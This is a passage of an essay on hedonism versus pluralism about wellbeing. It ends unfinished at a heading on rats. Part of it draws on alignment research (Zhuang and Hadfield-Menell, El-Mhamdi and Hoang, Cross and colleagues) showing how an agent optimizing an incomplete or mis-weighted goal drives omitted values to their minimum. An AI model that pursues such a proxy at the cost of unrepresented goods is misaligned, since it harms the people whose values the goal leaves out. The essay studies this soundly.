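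The hedonist tells Wendell to keep his judgement about the bath and give up the one about Phoebe, because he is directly acquainted only with the pleasure. Wendell asks why that matters. If the hedonist answers that "good" just means "pleasant", Wendell can ask how he is supposed to know that, since he isn't directly acquainted with the truth of a definition either.

### How hedonists can answer

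Hedonists can answer by defending their view through reflection, without claiming that we can feel the goodness of pleasure. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend hedonistic utilitarianism in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), a book about Sidgwick's ethics. Curbera Luis, in *Reseña de Lazari-Radek, Katarzyna; Singer, Peter*, describes their position as non-naturalist and intuitionist, meaning that they think there are objective moral truths outside the natural world and that we can know some of them by intuition. Suikkanen (2014) explains that the book presents Sidgwick's moral philosophy as a search for a way of reasoning that could correct our confused everyday decisions.

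Singer changed his mind about what makes a life good. According to Oxford University Press's *Is pleasure all that matters?*, he thought for many years that persons' lives go well when certain of their preferences are satisfied. On such a view, Phoebe's wish to stay out of the machine could matter in itself, whereas for a hedonist it matters only through its effects on how people feel.

Carlsmith's point about intuition applies to this defence, since a pluralist can reflect just as carefully and still agree with Wendell. De Lazari-Radek and Singer therefore need an argument against other goods as well as one in favour of pleasure. In *O dwóch zarzutach przeciwko hedonizmowi* ("On two objections to hedonism"), De Lazari-Radek answers objections and refers readers to the book for the argument that pleasure is the only right end.

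The best answer for a hedonist who wants to keep the appeal to feeling is a second argument of Sinhababu's, which tries to show that goodness and pleasure are the same thing:

1. Something is good if and only if it should please every possible being with moral feelings.
2. Something should please a being if and only if it makes that being's pleasure accurate.
3. Pleasure is the only thing that makes the pleasure of all these beings accurate.
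4. So goodness is pleasure.

Sinhababu treats hope, pride and guilt as perceptions, which can match the world or fail to. He thinks a feeling can match its object in the same way for everyone only by resembling it. A picture is accurate when it looks like its subject, and feeling sad for a friend is accurate when the friend is sad. Hope is pleasant, so hope for pleasure is accurate. If the argument works, we detect goodness through introspection simply by detecting pleasure. When critics reply that other things are good too, Sinhababu returns to his argument that such beliefs come from unreliable processes.

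This gives Wendell the missing reason to connect pleasure with goodness. But the reason comes from a theory of accuracy, not from acquaintance, which was Carlsmith's point. The theory is also open to doubt, because a thermometer can be accurate about heat without being hot. Sinhababu allows that colour experiences may be accurate without resembling anything in the object. He rejects that model for moral feelings because it would make different beings' feelings accurate about different things, while morality must be the same for all. A pluralist can agree that morality is the same for all and say that hope is accurate whenever its object is good, whether that object is a pleasure or a friendship. Sinhababu could fairly reply that this leaves goodness unexplained.

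### From "pleasure is good" to "nothing else is"

Suppose acquaintance works, and anyone who feels pleasure can tell that it is good. Ross could agree, because pleasure was on his list of goods. Galileo saw four moons of Jupiter through his telescope, but that didn't show there were only four, and astronomers have since found dozens more. In the same way, introspection could reveal that pleasure is good without showing whether anything outside experience is also good.

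Hedonists need another premise to rule those out. Rawlette uses her definition, and Sinhababu uses the claim that all other moral beliefs come from unreliable sources. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, starts from the "experience requirement", which holds that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what their experiences are like. This would rule out benefits that nobody notices. But it applies only to what is good for someone, and it leaves open whether pleasantness is the only feature of experience that counts. A pluralist could accept it and still say that understanding a proof benefits a person more than an equally pleasant daydream.

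Because an unreliable process sometimes produces true beliefs, Sinhababu says in *The epistemic argument for hedonism* that we should doubt other values rather than deny them. This is weaker than the claim that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. A hedonist who is certain of that claim can be sure that a greater amount of pleasure would make up for the loss of every friendship, but someone who only doubts that friendship has final value can't.

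## Why the agreement holds now and how it can end

Hedonists today rarely have to choose between greater pleasure and having any friends, because people seldom get the greatest pleasures without friends. Whether that stays true depends on why pleasure and the other goods go together. Someone who searched very hard for the most pleasant life might pick an unusual one with slightly less friendship than another life offered, which is a small loss to a pluralist. Someone who invented a new source of pleasure might make friendship unnecessary for pleasure, and the pluralist's loss can then be very large.

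### Mood, satisfaction and meaning today

Different survey measures of well-being already produce different rankings. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives examples from an article on happiness research in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*. Scandinavian countries rank highest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, with 10 as the best possible life. Latin American countries rank highest when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries rank highest when people report how meaningful their lives are. The Happier Lives Institute's finding about income shows a similar gap between satisfaction and mood.

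Alexander still thinks "happiness" refers to something real. A millionaire who surfs, hikes and plays with his children is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain, whichever measure we use. We learn the word from clear cases like these, so two people can form different ideas of happiness but still agree on nearly every question. They might notice the difference only when comparing a satisfied Finn who feels little positive emotion with a less satisfied Costa Rican who feels a lot.

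Country rankings are weak evidence about individuals, though. Countries differ in wealth, religion and language, and we can't tell from a country's rank how closely mood and meaning are correlated among its people.

Alexey Guzey doubts that positive emotion and meaning go together at all. In *Contra Scott Alexander's "The Tails Coming Apart as Metaphor for Life"*, he argues that the most meaningful life is a constant fight against adversity for an important goal, so people have to give up positive emotion to get meaning. He quotes the head of a start-up who describes almost unbearable stress and can't stop thinking about work on a date, but is more passionate about the job than they had ever imagined. He also quotes a Vietnam veteran who loved the war and feels he can't tell anybody.

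These are anecdotes, and the veteran says the war was fun, so he isn't an example of meaning without pleasure. Guzey then thinks of things people both enjoy and find deeply meaningful. He concludes that nobody can survey every way of living, and that people will notice whichever examples suit their story. This counts equally against Alexander's diagram of happiness and Guzey's own claim that meaning requires giving up pleasure.

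Even if many meaningful lives are unpleasant, hedonists and pluralists may agree about them. A hedonist can still prefer such a life if it benefits enough other people, as with Smart's ambitious brother. They disagree about a meaningful life only when it brings people too little pleasure, now or later, to make up for the suffering and lost pleasure it involves. A scholar who spends forty miserable years on a question that interests nobody else might be an example.

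### Choosing the best of a million lives

If pleasure and the other goods are closely but not perfectly correlated, the case with the most pleasure will rarely also have the most of the other goods. Lewis (2014) explains this general pattern in *Why the tails come apart*. For example, tall men tend to be better at basketball, but the best players aren't the tallest men.

Lewis imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, and that the two are unrelated. He measures both in *standard deviations*, a unit for how far scores typically spread around the average. If ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, about 500 are 3 above. Because the second group is so much larger, it probably includes someone who is also extremely conscientious, while the group of ten probably doesn't. That person may well be richer than all ten. So the most intelligent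 person usually isn't the richest, even though more intelligence never reduces wealth.

We can work out how much this effect would cost a pluralist. Give each of a million possible lives one score for pleasure and another for all other goods. Let both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a correlation of 0.9. On average, the most pleasant life scores about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean for pleasure. To find its expected score for other goods, we multiply by the correlation:

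0.9 × 4.9 ≈ 4.4

Only about six of the million lives would score higher than 4.4 for other goods. A pluralist who weights the two scores equally would value the hedonist's choice at 4.86 + 4.38 = 9.24. The pluralist's own choice would be worth about 9.48 on average, so the hedonist's choice is less than 3 per cent worse by the pluralist's standard.

A wider search doesn't change this much. With a trillion lives instead of a million, the most pleasant one scores about 7.1 for pleasure and 6.4 for other goods. The gap between the scores grows from 0.5 to 0.7, but the score for other goods rises too. If hedonism and pluralism could diverge only in this way, a pluralist would want the hedonist to search as widely as possible.

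The small loss depends on normal distributions. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when someone selects for a measure that equals the true goal plus a gap. If the goal and the gap are both normally distributed, the correlation between the measure and the goal among the top cases falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. With some other distributions, further selection stops improving the goal after a certain point. But if very large gaps are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the correlation among the top cases becomes negative, and selecting harder makes the goal worse.

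In that last situation, a correlation of 0.9 gives little protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that keeping fewer than about the top half of cases can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

Most of their results assume that the size of the gap is independent of the goal. They also describe a worst case without this assumption, in which the largest gaps occur where the goal is lowest and selection can do unlimited harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a general treatment that also drops the assumption. For pleasure, a very large gap would be a life with far more pleasure than its friendships and knowledge could explain. Ordinary ways of living seem to produce few such lives, but an invention could produce many.

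### Adding one new option

Suppose we add one more life to the million. A device gives this person a pleasure score of 20, but their score for other goods is −5, about as low as anyone's. The correlation across all 1,000,001 lives is still 0.90 to two decimal places, yet a hedonist who picks the most pleasant life now gets one of the worst for other goods. The correlation accurately summarized the original lives, but we couldn't have used it to predict what the new device would do.

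This is a more serious form of *Goodhart's law*, the tendency of a statistical pattern to break down when people rely on it to control something. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished. The *regressional* kind comes from an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal, as in Lewis's examples. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) summarizes the other three. In the *extremal* kind, the relationship between the measure and the goal is different at the extremes. In the *causal* kind, the measure doesn't bring about the goal, so changing the measure may not change the goal. In the *adversarial* kind, people game the measure.

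Producing pleasure directly can end the agreement between hedonism and pluralism, mainly because of the direction of causation. Friendship has caused pleasure, so lives with friends have tended to be pleasant. But raising someone's pleasure with an electrode does not give them a friend, and it may remove a reason to look for one.

Alexander compares moral theories to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, because they all go to the same places. After West Oakland, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. In the same way, utilitarians, religious believers and people who follow strict moral rules all recommend giving to charity and condemn stealing from the poor. Alexander thinks they all learned what morality is from the same ordinary cases, so you can't tell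 from those cases which theory a person holds.

He adds the train analogy because he doubts that the tails picture is strong enough. The person with the best grip still has strong arms, but a religious believer would find a universe of nervous tissue in euphoria "completely abominable" rather than second best. The example of the million lives shows the same contrast. Selection alone gives the pluralist 4.4, only a little less than the pluralist could have had, while the device gives −5.

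Alexander adds that a single person may want to follow several lines at once. This is easy while the lines share a track, but past the junction, someone who cares about both pleasure and human relationships will find it repugnant to follow either line alone to its end. The conclusion Alexander draws from this about what morality is depends on his view that morality comes from our own attitudes.

Hedonism and pluralism have agreed because pleasure has had a limited set of causes until now. The comparison to lines that share a track describes their split well but doesn't explain this earlier agreement.

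### Pleasure without lives

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, argues that the greatest possible amount of pleasure might not involve lives at all. At present, only living beings feel pleasure, and the human ones remember the past, make plans and change their minds. Unless a new technique changes this, anyone who wants more pleasure has to improve lives like these or create more of them. Total pleasure has therefore been a good stand-in for the number and quality of happy lives, and writers on the long-term future often move from one to the other without comment. The post cites an essay in which Bostrom seems to equate creating as many worthwhile lives as possible with maximizing total wellbeing.

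A computer simulation could separate pleasure from the other goods that usually accompany it. A programmer could simulate the state of mind of someone about to propose marriage, then the experience of hearing "yes", and run the two on a loop. This would probably take much less computation than simulating the years of the relationship that led up to the proposal. The loop would contain a great deal of joy but no courtship, marriage, or second person.

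Even minds with longer histories might never meet, because simulating their interactions would take more computing. The post compares them to players in the online game *World of Warcraft*. A hundred players who are far apart each need only a connection to the server, but when they gather in one place, the game has to show every player what all the others are doing, and the amount of computing rises steeply. Simulated people who know each other would likewise have to represent each other's minds, while someone living alone, like Robinson Crusoe, would have to represent only trees and rocks.

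Suppose that running a mind costs 1 unit of computing and that each other mind it represents costs another 0.01. A thousand solitary minds then cost 1,000 units. If all thousand know each other, each one represents 999 others, and the total is:

1,000 + (1,000 × 999 × 0.01) = 10,990

With the same resources, a hedonist could run about eleven solitary minds for every sociable one, so the sociable minds would need to be eleven times as happy to produce as much happiness in total. The comparison with a crowded game probably exaggerates the problem, because people don't need to know everybody. If each mind had 20 friends, it would need 1.2 times the resources of a solitary mind, and company would only have to make it 20 per cent happier. But a hedonist designer who could set each mind's happiness at will would have no reason to use even those extra resources on company.

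The pleasure that takes the fewest resources to produce might be even stranger, such as one excitable butterfly's experience of sipping nectar from a marigold, repeated as many times as possible. The post's author would not want to fill the universe with it.

A hedonist can reply that pleasure needs consciousness, and that consciousness may need memory, beliefs or a sense of oneself as lasting through time. If so, the most efficient source of pleasure might closely resemble a life. But the agreement between hedonism and pluralism would then depend on an unsettled question about what consciousness requires.

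A hedonist could instead hold that pleasure counts only when it is part of something like a human life. According to the post, this change is welcome but raises problems. There would have to be some reason why pleasure needs a life around it, and that reason might show that something else about lives is valuable too. The condition could also exclude the pleasures of some animals. Mill's critics raised a similar difficulty about his higher pleasures.

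### A goal that omits some goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about agents whose goals leave out some of what people value. They describe each state of the world by a number of attributes. For this dispute, the attributes could be pleasure, friendship and knowledge. The proof rests on these assumptions:

- People's utility, their overall valuation of a state, rises whenever any attribute rises.
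- More of any attribute uses up more of a limited resource.
- No attribute can fall below its own minimum.
- The agent's goal rises with every attribute that it includes, but it omits at least one.

Their first theorem is that if the agent's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its goal is at its minimum in that state. Suppose the goal includes only pleasure and some friendship is left. The agent could still raise its score by removing a little of the friendship and spending the resources on pleasure, so it hasn't reached a final state.

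A minimum need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it may not even be worse than the alternatives. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. One is that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The other is that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable. This second condition holds, for example, if utility and resource costs are both sums of separate amounts for each attribute, the cost per unit of every attribute never falls below some positive amount, and the utility each further unit adds for the resources it uses falls steadily towards zero.

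To see why the minimum matters, let *P* be pleasure and *F* be friendship, neither of which can fall below 0. Suppose resources allow any combination where *P*² + *F*² is at most 100, and a pluralist values the result at *P* + *F*. The pluralist would choose about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1. The hedonist would choose 10 of pleasure and no friendship, for a total of 10. The hedonist's choice eliminates friendship, as the first theorem requires, but by the pluralist's measure it loses only about 30 per cent of the possible value. Friendship may have a natural minimum, since nobody can have fewer than zero friends, but freedom might not, because coercion can keep getting more severe.

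The assumption about resources matters most for hedonism. It implies that the agent can always reduce friendship to make room for more pleasure. In most lives today, losing friends leaves a person with less pleasure. The theorem doesn't apply while the greatest pleasures require friendship, but it could apply once something else can replace friendship.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. The first is to require the agent to leave the omitted attributes exactly as it found them. If its goal otherwise ranks states as people would, any change that improves its score is then also better for people. The second is for people to keep revising the goal to cover whatever they currently care about most, which works if the agent changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources.

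The philosopher Sven Neth objects that the model covers only goals that leave attributes out, but a goal might include every attribute and still be too simple. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report this objection and extend the model to goals that include every attribute but give them the wrong weights. In their example, an agent that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction may still choose to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

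They prove that, when the possible states are bounded, a mistaken weighting can reduce value to a given level only if some efficient state is that bad. In an efficient state, no attribute can rise without another falling. This result concerns disagreements between pluralists. Suppose one pluralist values friendship *F* and knowledge *K* at 2*F* + *K*, but the agent maximizes *F* + 2*K*. If resources allow any combination with *F* + *K* up to 10, the agent provides only knowledge, and the pluralist gets 10 out of a possible 20. If they allow any combination with *F*² + *K*² up to 100, the agent provides about 4.5 of friendship and 8.9 of knowledge, and the pluralist gets 17.9 out of a possible 22.4.

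So pluralists can agree on a complete list of goods and still favor very different outcomes, depending on which combinations of those goods are possible. But Cross and colleagues prove only that harmful weightings exist, not that they are likely. They also find that the worst outcomes require an unusual set of possible states.

### The mechanism that matters

The dispute between hedonists and pluralists depends on new sources of pleasure. If they were choosing only among familiar kinds of lives, a pluralist could let a hedonist choose and lose little, and both would get more of what they wanted as they considered more such lives.

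The agreement is likely to end when an agent can produce pleasure without the other things pluralists value. A very capable agent that could produce pleasure only through friendship, discovery and freedom would go on producing all three. Smart's electrode operator can bypass them with just some wires and a switch, without any great search. Strong optimization makes a break more likely because a capable agent is more likely to find or invent such a source of pleasure, and can use it everywhere instead of for a few hours in the evening.

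A larger survey might show that happy people have even more friends than we thought, but a new invention could still separate happiness from friendship. A more useful study would remove one normal cause of pleasure at a time and measure how much pleasure remains.

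## What each theory would ask an optimizer to build

If an agent can produce the most pleasure by creating it directly, a hedonist wants the agent to use all its resources that way. A pluralist might want it to use all of them that way, only a fraction, or none. Even pluralists with the same list of goods can disagree about this, because they can combine the goods in different ways.

### Adding and multiplying

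Imagine that the agent has one unit of resources and can divide it however it likes. If it spends the whole unit on ordinary lives, it gets 1 each of pleasure, friendship and knowledge. If it spends the unit on direct production of pleasure, it gets *k* of pleasure and nothing else. Whether *k* could really be large depends on what pleasure requires, but we can work out what each side would want at any value. When the agent puts a share *x* into direct production, it gets:

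pleasure = (1 − *x*) + *kx*

friendship = 1 − *x*

knowledge = 1 − *x*

A hedonist cares only about the first line. Once *k* exceeds 1, every resource moved to direct production adds pleasure, so the hedonist moves them all.

A pluralist who adds the three goods with equal weight values ordinary lives at 3 and direct production at *k*. When *k* is between 1 and 3, this pluralist puts all resources into ordinary lives, while the hedonist puts them all into direct production. Above 3, the pluralist also switches to direct production, and the two agree again on a world without friendship or knowledge. More powerful technology can therefore end the disagreement as well as start it. Giving friendship and knowledge more weight only raises the value of *k* at which the pluralist switches, to 101 if each counts for 50 times as much as pleasure. To rule out the switch, a pluralist has to say that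 no amount of pleasure can make up for the loss of friendship and knowledge, as Ross said about virtue.

Another pluralist might multiply the goods:

value = pleasure × friendship × knowledge

This resembles Smart's algebra for Mill, where a zero anywhere makes the whole zero. The agent should then spend nothing on direct production until *k* passes 3, and after that the best share is

*x* = (*k* − 3) / (3(*k* − 1))

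At *k* = 10 this share is 7/27, or about 26 per cent. As *k* grows, the share rises towards a third without reaching it. The limit is a third because the pluralist weights three goods equally, and with ten goods it would be a tenth.

At *k* = 10, the hedonist and both pluralists would therefore approve of moving the first quarter of the resources, but the pluralist who multiplies would not approve of moving any more.

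The pluralist who multiplies loses a larger share of value in the hedonist's world than the hedonist loses in the pluralist's. At *k* = 10, the hedonist's world has 10 of pleasure and no friendship or knowledge, so the pluralist scores it zero. The pluralist's own world has 3.33 of pleasure and 0.74 each of friendship and knowledge, which he scores at 1.83. It gives the hedonist a third of his maximum, because his score is proportional to pleasure. For the pluralist, the value of pleasure depends on how much friendship and knowledge accompany it.

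Reserving a small share of resources for ordinary life wouldn't change this result much. If the hedonist reserved 1 per cent, he would give up less than 1 per cent of his pleasure, but the pluralist's score would rise only to about 0.001. Reserving 10 per cent would raise it to 0.09, still a twentieth of the best possible score.

### Capping what pleasure can add

A pluralist can also add the goods but cap how much pleasure contributes. Suppose pleasure counts in full up to 2 units and any more counts for nothing. At *k* = 10 the agent needs only a ninth of its resources to reach the cap, and it should leave the rest in ordinary lives. At *k* = 100 it needs about 1 per cent, so this pluralist devotes fewer resources to direct production as technology improves.

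| Share of resources for direct production | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonist | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pluralist who adds | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pluralist who multiplies | 0% | 26% | 33% |
| Pluralist who adds, with pleasure capped at 2 | 0% | 11% | 1% |

With a cap, the hedonist loses proportionally more. He gets 2 of a possible 10 units of pleasure at *k* = 10, and 2 of a possible 100 at *k* = 100. The pluralist with the cap still counts 2 of the hedonist's units, against a best possible score of about 3.8 or 4, and so loses roughly half. The drawback of this protection is that once the world reaches the cap, the pluralist wouldn't give up the slightest friendship for any amount of extra pleasure. Even if the cap levelled off gradually, very large amounts of extra pleasure would still count for almost nothing.

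These sums add up all the pleasure in the world, whoever feels it. A pluralist might instead multiply the goods within each life and then add up the lives. If direct production means creating separate minds that only feel bliss, each scores zero, and this pluralist would spend nothing on them however large *k* became. If the extra pleasure goes to people who also have friends and knowledge, as with an evening at Smart's electrodes, the answer for a fixed number of equal lives is again 26 per cent.

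### Pummer's lopsided lives

An agent might also learn to produce goods other than pleasure efficiently. If another invention turned the unit of resources into 50 units of knowledge and nothing else, the pluralist who adds would choose it over direct pleasure at *k* = 10, and the world would contain no joy. Like the world of direct pleasure, it would have a great deal of one good and none of the others.

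In *Lopsided Lives*, Pummer (2017) builds an argument for hedonism on lives that have a great deal of knowledge, friendship and rationality, but no pleasure and a lot of pain. He grants that pluralists can easily explain why a life full of real love and knowledge seems better than a simulated life that feels exactly the same.

Philosophers disagree about whether a life without pleasure can be good for the person living it. Pummer relies on a weaker claim, which he calls *Enough Pain, Limited Well-Being*: if a life has no pleasure and at least some amount *P* of pain, there is a limit to how good it can be, whatever else it contains. Hedonism implies this. A pluralist who simply adds up goods and bads has to reject it, because enough knowledge would outweigh any finite pain. Pummer asks whether other pluralists can accept it without also accepting something too implausible.

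They might say that the limit applies only to lives with pain at or above the threshold *P*. Suppose two otherwise identical lives differ slightly in pain, with C just below *P* and D exactly at *P*. If both get the same enormous boost in knowledge and friendship, C can become as good as you like, while D stays below the limit. If the limit is 100 and the boost takes C to a million, D is worse than C by at least 999,900 because of a tiny amount of extra pain. Pummer calls this *hypersensitivity* and finds it very hard to believe. The extra pain in his example has no further effects, so it has to account for the whole difference in value by itself. His objection is therefore compatible with small causes having large effects, as when a runner wins a race by a fraction of a second.

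Multiplying goods leads to a milder version of the problem. If friendship and knowledge are at a million each, a life with 0.001 of pleasure scores a billion and a life with none scores zero. The problem is milder because, for any fixed amount of friendship and knowledge, a small enough loss of pleasure changes the score only slightly.

A pluralist could reply that *P* is vague, like the number of hairs that separates a bald man from one who isn't. Pummer answers that whether this reply works depends on what vagueness is. On one theory, there is a sharp boundary but nobody can know where it is, and on another, there is definitely a boundary somewhere but no fact about where. Either way, some tiny drop of pain makes the enormous difference. He leaves open whether a different theory of vagueness would help.

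The problem remains if we require some pleasure as well as limited pain. Life E can be just on the good side of both thresholds and life F just on the bad side, so the two lives still differ only slightly in pleasure and pain. A more interesting proposal is that each piece of knowledge or each friendship counts fully only when enough pleasure accompanies it. This is close to Yudkowsky's view that a discovery has its full value only when someone takes joy in it. Pummer compares life G, where every such good comes with just enough pleasure, with life H, where each comes with very slightly too little. If pleasure can vary continuously, we can make each shortfall so small that their total is still slight, however many goods there are.

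Instead of proposing a threshold, a pluralist might claim that no life could contain unlimited knowledge or friendship. That is true of human lives, but Pummer thinks a theory of wellbeing should cover any possible being, including one that lives for an extremely long time or thinks extremely fast. He also doesn't think the amount of pleasure in a life limits how much knowledge it can contain, since a long enough life could have all its pleasure and pain in one half and its learning in the other. Enjoying beauty does require pleasure, but he thinks we can consider the awareness of beauty apart from the pleasure.

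The remaining option is a cap on how much these goods can contribute. Pummer supposes a cap of 1,000, which a life approaches but never reaches, and compares four painless lives with 100 units of pleasure each:

| Life | Units of other goods | What they add to the life's value |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 5 | 300 |
| P | 200 | 999 |
| W | 500 | 999.99 |
| V | 20,000,000 | 999.999 |

The 195 units that separate Q from P are worth 699, while the nearly 20 million that separate W from V are worth only 0.009. Pummer finds it implausible that such a huge difference should hardly matter when a much smaller one matters a great deal. The cap on pleasure in the allocation example has the same drawback. This seems a less serious problem than hypersensitivity, though, because many people believe that the ten-thousandth friend adds less to a life than the first, and a hedonist gives friends no final value.

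For pluralists who reject his first claim, Pummer offers one that is harder to deny, about a life with no pleasure and with severe pain *at every moment*. Lives R and S differ by a slight amount of pain at each moment, and the threshold again leads to hypersensitivity. The pluralist can reply that nobody in constant agony could learn or love very much. Pummer responds by imagining a blissful life full of knowledge and swapping how pleasure and pain feel, leaving everything else the same, which results in an agonized life full of knowledge.

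He admits this won't persuade everyone, since attention to pain might crowd out attention to anything else. It also relies on the felt-quality theory of pleasure, which he favours. If pleasure is an attitude, as Feldman thinks, changing it might also change what the person wants and loves, so the rest of the life might not stay the same.

Pummer calls the combined pressure of these problems "the big crunch", because it pushes theories of wellbeing from a long list of goods back to a short one. He thinks one can reasonably find hedonism less implausible than either hypersensitivity or the denial of his claims about pain. He also mentions a good reply by Eden Lin, in a manuscript then unpublished. He accepts that similar arguments might support other simple theories. For example, there may also be a limit to how good a life of constant frustrated desire can be, which would favour the theory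 that only satisfied desires are good.

Some hedonists face the crunch as well. If higher pleasures trump lower ones, Crisp's puzzle about small differences returns as a kind of hypersensitivity. A hedonist who simply adds up pleasure avoids this, but must choose the faint pleasures of Crisp's oyster over Haydn's life if the oyster lives long enough. Pummer considers a hedonist who escapes by counting only the intensity of pleasure, not its duration. This view implies that one second at intensity 1,000 is better than 10,000 years at 999.99999, which Pummer calls plainly false. He thinks our belief that duration matters is much firmer than our discomfort about faint pleasures, so the crunch should push us no further than ordinary hedonism.

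### Value as a product of factors

Pummer considers how good a life is for the person living it. In *No Easy Eutopia*, written for the research organization Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) extend the question to the value of the whole future. They call a future "mostly-great" if it has at least half the value of the best one humanity could feasibly achieve, and they argue that only a narrow range of possible futures qualifies.

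Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the future could fall far short of its potential if people misjudge what makes lives go well. They attribute today's agreement between theories of wellbeing partly to the usual links between pleasure and other goods, which a civilization able to design new kinds of beings could break. Such a civilization might fill the future with "happiness machines" that are in bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. A pluralist might think this future had lost nearly everything of value. But if only experience matters, a future of friendship and achievement might waste resources that could have supported happiness machines. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which of these futures would be the mistake.

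A footnote in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* offers another explanation of today's agreement. Philosophers keep the theories that fit common intuitions about practical cases. Those theories can still disagree widely about other cases, just as curves that pass through the same few points can diverge outside the range of those points.

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that a future's value may be a product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, in which case one flaw could spoil it. For example, six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of only 0.02. In their simplest model, each factor is an independent random number between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48. Only about 1.5 per cent of futures score at least half as much as that, or 0.24.

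This model describes what happens when nobody is trying hard to bring about the best future. An agent that deliberately maximized the product would balance the factors, as the pluralist who multiplies does at *k* = 10. The model is a better guide to how that pluralist would fare if the agent had some other goal.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a post about the series of essays that includes this one, objects that factors between 0 and 1 leave out futures that are worse than nothing, such as one full of suffering wildlife. Moorhouse replies in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that he and MacAskill don't consider such futures unlikely, and left them out to keep the argument focused. But a pluralist who multiplies goods needs a separate rule for pain, because allowing negative factors can give a bad future a positive score. If misery makes pleasure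 −2, hatred makes friendship −1 and knowledge is 1, the product is +2.

The post also points out that with hundreds of factors, the average future would have almost none of the possible value. Carl Shulman draws a different conclusion in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* by MacAskill and finm (2025), which summarizes the essay. If value is that fragile, fixing one factor still leaves many others wrong, and the future remains a failure. He thinks far more is at stake in worlds where people tend to get everything right together. MacAskill agrees if there are 100 factors but thinks five may be different.

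Moorhouse, who posts as finm, adds that making the factors more correlated can raise the expected value even if none of them improves on average. If five factors always rose and fell together, the average product would be 1/6 instead of 1/32. Pleasure, friendship and knowledge tend to come together in ordinary life, which similarly raises the expected value for a pluralist who multiplies them. An invention that separated them could lower the product even if the average amount of each stayed the same.

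### Whether value has a ceiling

How much each side could lose also depends on whether value keeps growing with resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *unbounded* if it puts no limit on how good a world could be. On the version they take most seriously, twice the resources can produce twice the value. Humanity could eventually affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on this version an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best future's value.

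Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others, so resources also have to go to almost exactly the right use. For experiences, they cite a preliminary survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. People's ratings of remembered feelings are weak evidence of what redesigned minds could feel. But if Moorhouse and MacAskill are roughly right, a hedonist with an unbounded view will think any future not devoted to hedonium loses nearly all possible value.

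Hedonists can instead hold a *bounded* view. Suppose a world with *p* units of pleasure is worth *p*/(*p* + 1), which rises towards 1 but never reaches it. At *k* = 10, this hedonist still prefers to put everything into direct production, which yields a world worth 0.91. But the world of the pluralist who multiplies, with its 3.33 units of pleasure, is worth 0.77. That is about 85 per cent of the value of the hedonist's preferred world, compared with only a third on the unbounded view.

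Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that ceilings on value make good futures much easier to reach. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain vastly many other civilizations, humanity's contribution is so small that its value is nearly proportional to resources. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution can avoid this, but if the view adds up good and bad things separately, each with its own ceiling, as little as one part in 10²² devoted to bad things can stop a future from being mostly great. Hedonists and pluralists who held such a view might agree on a great deal, because both would be preoccupied with eliminating pain.

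If the view instead subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, many more futures come close to the best. But, oddly, if a million galaxies of good things exactly cancelled a million galaxies of bad things, adding one happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one. A commenter, OscarD, proposes multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that levels off, so that one more solar system would hardly change the result. MacAskill replies that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a view of this kind, and agrees that it avoids the sudden jump, but thinks it would probably make near-term extinction look very positive.

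These percentages measure each side's loss against its own best outcome, so they can't show which side loses more. If *k* rises from 10 to 20, ordinary lives fall from a tenth of the unbounded hedonist's maximum to a twentieth, even though the people living them are no less happy. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar reason for not scoring every theory from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the universe we could affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. Under that scoring, the discovery would have cut the weight of unbounded views in choices on a familiar scale to less than a billionth of what it had been. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare other ways of putting theories on a common scale, and find that different methods can rank the same two risky futures differently.

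## Whether pleasure can be produced without the rest of a life

The allocation example left open whether *k*, the pleasure that one unit of resources can produce directly, could be large. Smart assumed that electrodes could produce pleasure without its normal causes, because rats worked so hard to stimulate their own brains. Later research has made that assumption less secure.

### Rats at the lever

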